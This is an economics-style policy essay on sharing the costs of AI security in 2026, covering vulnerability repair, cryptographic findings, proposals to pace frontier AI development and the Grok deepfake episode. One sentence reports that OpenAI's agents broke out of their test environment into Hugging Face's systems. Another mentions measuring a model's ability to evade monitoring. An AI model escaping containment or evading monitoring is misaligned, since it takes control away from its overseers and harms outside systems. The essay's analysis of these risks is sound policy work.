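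Most of the cost can fall on the organisations that install the repair, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose finding a flaw costs $10,000, and checking and repairing it takes 60 hours at $80 an hour, or $4,800. If 100,000 organisations then each spend two hours at $50 an hour testing and installing the repair, that costs $10 million. Making discovery free would reduce the total by only about a tenth of one per cent.

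Free-riding is worst for the maintainer in this example, who does $4,800 of work and gets almost none of the benefit, while 100,000 organisations get the repair for nothing. Installation costs far more in total, but each organisation spends only $100 to protect itself, and most will do so willingly. Those that do not are likely to lack staff or to run equipment too old to update, which would cost much more than $100 to replace.

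### Correlated failures and unequal defences

On 7 May, a month after Glasswing began, the IMF warned that AI could make cyberattacks a threat to the whole financial system. Banks and payment companies share software, cloud services and networks. Advanced models greatly reduce the time and money needed to find flaws in these shared systems, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *IMF warns AI fuels security risks in financial sector* (2026). The IMF called the danger "correlated failures", meaning that many institutions fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Blockport's *IMF: Advanced AI models could threaten financial stability* notes that the IMF did not estimate the losses.

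Correlated failures are harder to respond to because they disable the helpers along with the victims. When one bank's systems fail, other banks can process its payments and specialists can travel to it. If systems fail at fifty banks in twenty countries in the same week, there are too few specialists to help every bank, and the countries that employ the specialists will probably look after their own banks first.

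The IMF also warned that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defences", as quoted in The Tribune's *IMF warns AI-driven cyber threats could destabilize global financial markets*. In June, Adrian and colleagues explained that these countries may be more exposed because they use much the same global software as rich ones but have fewer defenders, weaker supervision and less access to the most advanced defensive AI. Even when a software company sends everyone the same repair, institutions in poorer countries may install it later. Many also buy custom banking programs from small suppliers that are slow to issue repairs.

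Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that AI is less effective against custom software, but that protection may not last as models improve. The speed of attacks is already a problem for everyone. Their note cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year before. An institution that takes a month to install a repair needs some other way to limit the damage.

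The note therefore recommends dividing networks so that an attacker who enters one part cannot reach the rest, and practising recovery. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026), published in July by a co-author of the note, also called for system-wide exercises with AI scenarios, more sharing of threat information, and investment in defensive AI. A country can do much of this alone, and it resembles the private protection that players bought in the laboratory games. Divided networks are expensive, so the institutions with the weakest defences are again the least likely to have them.

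### When a rich country gains by paying for a poor one

Finding a flaw is close to a best-shot good, because once one defender has found it and told the maintainers, nobody gains from finding it again. It is not purely best-shot, since different teams find different flaws and their discoveries add up. Writing the repair is also close to best-shot, because one good repair serves everyone. Installing it is closer to a weakest-link good, at least where organisations depend on one another.

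Suppose ten banks share a payment network that stops whenever an attacker breaks into any of them. Over a year, a bank that has installed its repairs has a 0.5% chance of a break-in, and a bank that has not has a 5% chance. If break-ins are independent, the chance that the network stops is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9% when all ten are up to date, and

1 − (0.995⁹ × 0.95) ≈ 9.2% when one has fallen behind.

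One neglected bank nearly doubles the risk for everybody. If a stoppage costs a rich member $10 million, bringing the neglected bank up to date is worth about $430,000 a year to that member. Spending the money on its own systems instead, and halving its own risk, would gain it only about $23,000. Even a bank that cares only about itself would therefore do better to help the weakest member.

The rich banks may still fail to help. If the repairs cost $1 million, because the neglected bank needs new machines and staff, no single member would gain enough to justify paying for them alone. The nine others would together gain almost $3.9 million, but each would prefer that the other eight paid. They need an agreement to share the bill, and they are in a good position to make one because they already run a network together.

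If two banks have neglected the same repair, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into both, so paying to fix only one hardly reduces the risk. Most of the benefit comes when the last bank makes the repair. A donor that can afford to help only half of the banks may therefore get much less than half of the protection, and has reason to wait until others promise to fund the rest.

The rich banks could also disconnect the neglected one. That would protect them for little money, but its customers would lose their link to the rest of the world. Adrian and colleagues argue instead that regulators should coordinate so that resilience "does not depend on the weakest-link jurisdiction". They want scarce computing power to go first to the suppliers of financial software in emerging economies, where one improvement protects many banks. That is probably cheaper than helping the banks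 one by one, although each bank still has to install the improvements.

### Restricted or wider access to defensive AI

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers could use it as easily as defenders. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft announcement, leaked before the launch, that predicted models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". In June the company still had no safeguards it considered strong enough for general release, and it knew of no other developer that had them.

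Restricting access to the model also helps people outside the group. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software can have the repair. Many of the resulting repairs were therefore public goods, even though access to the model was a club good. Anthropic chose many of the June entrants because other organisations around the world rely on their code.

This works only for software that a member maintains. Repairing a web browser does not fix a custom program that a small local supplier wrote for a bank in a poorer country, and the bank cannot scan its own software with the best model. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but after the June expansion it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand.

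The delay was also short. Adrian and colleagues note that OpenAI announced cybersecurity models with broadly similar abilities soon after Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first keep the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. Restrictions by careful companies allow time for repairs only until a less careful company has an equally good model.

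Defenders had not made enough progress to feel safe. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their appeal for "collective action". The signatories have a commercial interest in selling defences, but the warning fits Anthropic's description of the backlog.

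The case for restricting the model was therefore strongest in April, when few others were as capable and the most widely used software had many flaws it could find. That case weakens as rivals catch up and large companies complete their repairs. After that, most of the remaining risk is to organisations outside the group, and keeping defensive tools from them protects fewer and fewer people.

Glasswing's members must meet Anthropic's security requirements, which is sensible because a thief could steal access from a careless member. But the organisations that most need help would often fail to meet them. Instead of opening the model to everyone, a national cybersecurity agency or a regional centre that meets the requirements could scan software for banks and hospitals that cannot. Somebody would have to pay for its staff, and it would need a guarantee that no foreign government could cut off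 its access overnight. After June, a private company cannot give that guarantee by itself.

### The cryptographic findings

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large quantum computer would be able to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual methods on the internet, because it could solve the problems behind them far faster than an ordinary computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, and organisations have begun a slow move to them.

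In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the AI model Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a new standard, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. Each took about a week and $100,000, far less than replacing a widely adopted standard would cost. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was still choosing its new cryptographic methods.

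Checking the flaws that AI finds in cryptography takes experts. As Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can confirm a complete attack by running it, but a subtler result may need a proof. A computer can check the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. As with software flaws, AI has made cryptographic flaws easier to find, but much of the checking still falls to a small number of people.

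On 30 November Anthropic published a larger set of results on lattices, the multidimensional grids on which NIST's main post-quantum standards rest. Two weeks earlier, it had sent them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new quantum attack falls far short of breaking the standards. Breaking them this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks need, and even those are far from practical. The panel expected the new attack to improve but could not tell whether it would become practical.

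CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can support, and build systems that can switch methods quickly. It also urged AI companies to publish which systems they had tried and failed to break, and how hard they had tried. Companies have little commercial reason to report failed attempts, but everyone who relies on those systems would benefit. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the panel has 21 experts, which is a small number for a judgement that so many countries rely on.

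Two days later the public learned of other findings, which the companies had disclosed only in private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, issued a statement with two other US bodies. The three bodies said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that the bodies themselves saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies responded by urging everyone to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible, and that British officials confirmed an undisclosed problem.

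On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026) noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no vulnerable method and seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work.

Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

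### Secrecy and the reported pause

Secrecy protects systems that people have not yet replaced, but it also makes replacing them harder. A hospital that knows which method has failed can replace that one first. Without the details, it has to treat everything old as suspect or trust its suppliers to choose what to replace. Soghoian describes well-informed people piecing together answers from hints in the official guidance, and fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings also unsettled markets.

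All but a few governments have to decide how much to spend on an urgent replacement without seeing the evidence that it is needed, which puts them in the weakest position. A finance minister who doubts the warning can wait to see whether richer countries act first, as players in the laboratory games waited for others to pay.

The US government has reportedly gone further than secrecy. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see significant findings first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes these accounts and denies that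 it is slowing AI. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts said such controls would harm national security. Public goods theory offers some support for this view. If finding flaws is a best-shot good, stopping the best finders leaves the world relying on the next best, which may be a foreign intelligence service that keeps the flaws secret.

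The theory supports a pause limited to research on the old methods better than it supports a general one. Once governments have told everyone to abandon those methods, finding another weakness in them adds little, because the remedy is the same, and it creates one more secret that somebody could steal. Research on the new methods is more useful, because a weakness found now, before most of the world has installed them, is far cheaper to correct than one found in ten years.

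Giving the NSA a first look raises a problem other than free-riding. An intelligence agency can use a secret flaw to read other countries' messages, but loses that ability once everyone repairs it. The agency may therefore withhold a public good, knowledge of the flaw, even if sharing it would cost nothing. Other governments would know this and might trust American warnings less. A fixed deadline for the agency to tell foreign maintainers and standards bodies what it has learned could reassure them.

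### Paying to replace the world's encryption

In 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director estimated that moving federal civilian systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The office assumed that agencies would have about a decade to make the change. Its estimate leaves out military and intelligence systems, state governments and all private companies, so the national total must be much larger.

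Organisations may now have less time to move to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NSA also told owners of national security systems to speed up, shortly before a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Soghoian expects a rushed migration to be far more costly than a planned one, because organisations have less time to test and may bring down important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have enough engineers to manage the faster pace, but a provincial hospital or a small central bank probably doesn't.

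Evidence on which countries lag is mostly indirect because few governments have published comparable cost estimates or progress reports. The IMF's findings on slow repairs suggest that poorer countries will also be slow to replace encryption, since both tasks need the same scarce staff and depend on the same small suppliers. But a phone maker or cloud company can upgrade its customers everywhere at once, so a poor country whose citizens mostly use recent phones and large online services may do better than its budget suggests. Rich countries also have a lot of old equipment and custom systems, which are harder to upgrade.

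Organizations that are slow to upgrade their encryption affect others, because two computers can use only an encryption method that both support. A German bank that has upgraded must still use an old method with a foreign partner that has not, or end the connection. Waiting is already risky, because the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they can break the old methods. The partner's system limits how safe the German bank's messages to it can be, so the bank has a selfish reason to help pay for the partner's upgrade.

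Charging whoever caused the problem works poorly here. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses "have always existed", and the mathematicians who designed the old methods decades ago did nothing wrong. An AI company that finds and reports a weakness has done the public a service, and billing it for the consequences would encourage the next company to keep quiet. The case for charging a company would be much stronger if it had released a model with poor safeguards and so helped criminals exploit a weakness.

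The remaining bases for dividing the cost are benefit and ability to pay. Rich countries will probably help with the connections they use themselves, such as payment links between banks, out of self-interest. But self-interest gives them little reason to protect patient records at a rural clinic abroad. The clinic will have to rely on aid, or on a supplier that upgrades the clinic's systems along with those of richer customers.

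## Proposals for a coordinated slowdown of AI development

Repairing flaws limits the damage from existing AI models. During 2026, leaders and employees of several frontier developers also proposed slowing work on more capable models so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. A slowdown is a mutual-restraint good because everyone shares the added safety and any developer that doesn't slow down can undo it.

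### What companies and their staff asked for

In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, a narrower request than the industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) reported it was urging. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It acknowledged that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes, but proposed none of these.

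OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also call for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

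In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not specify who would decide to use the tools or how much development should then slow. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

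By September some leaders wanted to slow down immediately. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

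Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably, though a favourable response is not an enforceable commitment. Two months later Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

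### The search for a common limit

Pachocki made the idea more concrete in November (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

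On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what the consequence would be for breaking the rules.

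Amodei published a second essay the same day. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators with employee-level access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, which is slightly at odds with Anthropic's June statement that it would probably join a verified pause.

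Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in the proposed measure, perplexity. One is that it reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

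*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 and would have hit a limit first, even though it scored lower on the same measure (137 against 149). Kaplan also thought that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity on paper without making it any weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour.

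Davidmanheim also noticed a problem with the units. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them. Suppose two models give the right word a one-in-four chance. If one reads the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other reads it as two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, and it looks much closer to the limit. Measuring perplexity per letter would solve this, but it would not address Kaplan's objections.

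Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game, though each added measure gives developers more to dispute. Setting a known limit is still worth some dispute, because groups in the laboratory games cooperated much better when they knew the threshold.

### A race between two developers

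Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the prisoner's dilemma, the usual explanation for why no company slows down first. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

The table shows invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two developers, X and Y, with X's result first in each cell. The two columns on the right assume that each company that races also creates a 4% chance of a disaster that would cost X and Y $100 billion each.

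| | No danger: Y slows | No danger: Y races | 4% danger: Y slows | 4% danger: Y races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 13 | 10, 10 | −4, 9 |
| **X races** | 13, 0 | 5, 5 | 9, −4 | −3, −3 |

Without the danger, X earns 13 instead of 10 by racing if Y goes slowly, and 5 instead of 0 if Y races. The same is true for Y, so both race and earn 5 each, although they would earn 10 each if both went slowly.

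With the danger included, racing against a slow rival earns X 9 instead of 10, so X prefers to slow down if Y does. But if Y races, X loses less by racing too. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which both companies slow down or both race, so neither gains by breaking a slowdown agreement that the other is keeping.

The result depends on how large the danger is. Let *d* be the expected loss that each racer adds for each company. Racing then gains X 3 − *d* if Y slows and 5 − *d* if Y races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 3 and a coordination game when it is between 3 and 5. Above 5, each company should slow down whatever the other does. In the coordination game, X should slow down if it thinks the chance that Y will do so is at least

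(5 − *d*)/2.

That chance is one in two at a danger of 4%, and three in four at 3.5%. Inspections can give X that confidence, but an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties.

These figures include only the companies' own losses. If the disaster would also cost the rest of the world $10 trillion, each company that raced at a 2% danger would impose an expected loss of $200 billion on outsiders, and both would still race. If the companies disagree about the danger, one that puts it at 6% will slow down alone and lose the market to a rival that puts it at 2%.

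### Why stable treaties are often small

With more than two players, some can benefit from an agreement without joining it. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), where he called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a simplified model, each of ten identical countries can restrain itself at a cost of 10, and its restraint gives every country, itself included, a benefit of *b*. The *k* members of a treaty restrain themselves only if their combined benefit from each member's restraint, *kb*, is at least 10.

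| Benefit to each country (*b*) | Stable number of members | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

Suppose *b*, the benefit each country receives from each member's restraint, is 4. Three members then each receive 12 and pay 10. If one leaves, the other two would receive only 8 each, so they stop, and the leaver loses its gain of 2. A fourth country would pay 10 to join and receive only 4 more, so it stays out. When *b* is 1.2, restraint is worthwhile only with at least nine members, so if one of the nine leaves, the other eight stop.

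In this model, large treaties are stable only when they achieve little. When cooperation is very valuable, a few countries will restrain themselves even if the others do not, and the others know they can benefit without doing the same. Barrett reached a similar conclusion when countries could choose how much to do. In one version, each unit of effort brings the same benefit, but costs rise with the square of the effort. A member of a treaty with *k* members then has no reason to leave only if *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, so a stable treaty has at most three members, however many countries there are.

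Three countries might be enough for AI, because the most capable developers are in two countries. Mowshowitz includes the suggestion that the United States and China could begin alone. But the temptation to leave is probably greater than with a climate treaty, because a country outside an AI slowdown might take the lead rather than just save money. The threat that holds Barrett's treaty together is also less believable for AI. If one country left, the others would have to start racing again, which they may not want to do if they think racing could destroy them. Trade penalties on non-members are another way to hold a treaty together.

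### Paying members to stay

Side payments can help when countries differ, as real ones do. *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus, 2004) proposes that each coalition member first receive what it could get by leaving, and that the members then divide what remains.

Suppose that racing would be worth 70 to a leading country and 40 to a follower, and that slowing down together would be worth 50 to the leader and 90 to the follower. The leader refuses to slow down, even though the total would rise from 110 to 140. Under the sharing scheme, each country gets what it would have gained from racing, and they divide the remaining 30. If they split it equally, the follower pays the leader 35, so the leader ends up with 85 and the follower with 55, each 15 more than in a race.

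Payments cannot always keep countries in a treaty. If a fourth country joined the three in the first row of the table above, the four would have 24 to divide among them. Each could get 12 by leaving, so they would need at least 48 to keep everyone in.

China also seems unlikely to pay the United States cash for slowing down. A country behind the leader could offer other compensation, such as accepting inspections, supplying minerals or stopping its companies from copying American models. Any compensation should probably come in yearly instalments, so that a country that leaves the agreement loses the rest.

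### Who would bear the cost of slowing down

Developers would lose sales of the models they delayed, and perhaps their lead. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. How much developers would lose depends on the method. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose shifting computing power away from research on capabilities. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company could then sell far more of its existing models, though new ones would arrive later. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

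Investors have paid for the profits they expect from future models. If they discount those profits by 10% a year, a slowdown that delayed them all by a year would cut a company's value by about 9%. For Anthropic, which Fortune valued at almost $1 trillion in June, that would be around $90 billion. The loss would be smaller if sales of current models held up, or if the slowdown prevented a disaster that would have ruined the company.

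Countries behind the leaders would have mixed interests in a slowdown. They would gain time to repair software, train staff and develop their own models. But they would also wait longer for useful technology, and a fixed limit might stop their developers just as they caught up.

People waiting for medical advances could lose the most from a slowdown, and no side payment can compensate someone who dies before a cure arrives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years. A slowdown that leaves more computing power for existing models would reduce this loss, because medical researchers could keep using them. But a slowdown would also make everyone exposed to an AI-driven shock safer, especially in countries with weak defences.

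### Stopping alone and protecting a lead

Critics of the July statement asked why the industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop by itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this objection alongside complaints about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, and about naivety over China.

Anthropic said in June that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was ahead. The payoff table supports this argument when the danger is moderate, but not for a company that believes the danger is extreme, since that company should stop even if its rivals continue. A company can also do some useful things alone without giving up much, such as letting outsiders check how it uses its computing power.

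The companies have one good reason to involve governments, which is that an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause. A government could remove that obstacle with a narrow exemption that lets companies agree on safety limits but not on prices.

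Others distrust the people calling for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on its form. Under a fixed limit on capability, the leader stops first and its rivals catch up, so it loses most of its advantage. If every company must improve at half its former speed, the leader stays ahead and its rivals need twice as long to reach its current level. Expensive licences would also favour large companies. The measure of capability affects when each company reaches the limit, so those companies should not choose it.

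### Verification and conditional promises

Anthropic acknowledges that training runs, which use general-purpose chips, are much easier to hide than missile silos. A company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and similar agreements show that rivals can inspect each other, but their inspection systems took decades to build.

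In the most developed proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every form of slowdown needs this, because a company could evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Audits would work best for large data centres that the auditors know about. Hidden data centres in other countries are a harder problem, which governments would have to address.

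Inspections must be reliable enough to deter cheating. In the payoff table without danger, X gains 3 by cheating when its rival slows down. If inspectors would catch X half the time, the penalty must be more than 6 to deter it.

Developers could also promise to slow down if a certain event occurs. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have them pause together when tests find sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause in that case. Such a finding would supply the trigger that Anthropic left unspecified in June, although developers would still have to agree on which tests count.

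In a coordination game, a developer risks little by promising to slow down if others do, because keeping the promise never leaves it behind. But if every developer promises only to follow, none will slow down first. To avoid this, the promises could take effect together on a set date, once enough developers have signed and passed an audit. Like the refund promise for a threshold good, this would protect those who sign if too few others join.

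### China and the official positions

A slowdown by American companies alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. If Chinese developers were eight months behind and moved at half their present speed without new American work to follow, they would need sixteen months to catch up.

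That might be enough for urgent safety work, but not for a slowdown of many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the risk will become very small only after a slowdown that long, which would probably require a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

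US policy has favoured speed. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes AI as a race that the United States must win. At the United Nations that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. The July 2026 statement has some support in Congress. Congressman Josh Gottheimer calls for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), but he does not speak for the administration.

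Chinese officials speak more favourably of international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the Chinese government published a plan for global AI governance. The plan includes cooperation on safety, but also more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI, and it contains no proposal to slow frontier development. An offer to discuss safety may still be a useful start, since the two governments could work on inspection methods before either agrees to any limit.

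## Who declares an AI emergency and who must respond

A slowdown might make AI emergencies rarer, but someone still has to recognise them and act. Governments had to improvise in January 2026, when people were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. More than a dozen governments and regulators objected within about a month, but none of them could stop it worldwide, and no international body was responsible for doing so.

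### The Grok deepfakes

Users of Musk's social network, X, could give Grok a photograph and tell it to undress the person shown. This began in December 2025, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women, and 2% appeared to show under-18s (The Star, *How AI 'deepfakes' became Elon Musk's latest scandal*, 2026).

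Estimates of the number of child sexual abuse images depend on the definition used. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000, but Australia's online safety regulator said that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the threshold in Australian law.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to restrict Grok, according to *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026). The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) gives the dates of most of the other actions.

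| Date in 2026 | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Ordered X to remove the content and report back within 72 hours |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok |
| 14 January | California | Demanded answers from xAI |
| January | Britain and Australia | Opened investigations |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks, as EU law requires |
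| 3 February | France | Raided X's Paris office and summoned Musk for questioning in April |
| 3 February | Britain | Opened a second investigation, under data protection law |

Brazil also gave xAI a deadline to stop the images, reported as 30 days by The Herald and five days by Just Security. Japan and Canada made their own inquiries.

xAI first limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. On 14 January it restricted image editing and blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them. Malaysia restored access that month after X added safeguards, and the Philippines agreed to do the same when the developer promised to remove the image-manipulation tools. X also removed about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts after India complained.

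The investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block the site, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. But Ofcom did not reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law until October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. In December, as an EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect, Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more rules or just had to enforce its existing ones.

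### What separate national action left undone

Just Security seems too harsh in calling the global response a failure. xAI changed its product within two weeks of India's order, and two countries got further concessions by cutting off access. But xAI made one of its main changes country by country, which limited the benefit.

If xAI had removed the ability from Grok altogether, everyone would have been safer, including people in countries that had done nothing. Blocking by location made the protection excludable. It also left a gap in the countries that had it, because the block depends on where the user is, and the person in the photograph may be elsewhere. A woman in London is still exposed to users in any country where the tool works, so this is a weakest-link problem in which her safety depends on the most permissive country.

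An example with invented figures shows what acting together could have added. Removing an image tool worldwide would cost a company $20 million a year, and each of five countries is worth $10 million a year to it. If one country threatens to block the whole service unless the tool is removed everywhere, the company would rather lose that country. If three countries make the threat together, the company stands to lose $30 million and gives in. Each of the five would prefer that three of the others made the threat, because blocking a popular service annoys its users and may anger the company's home government.

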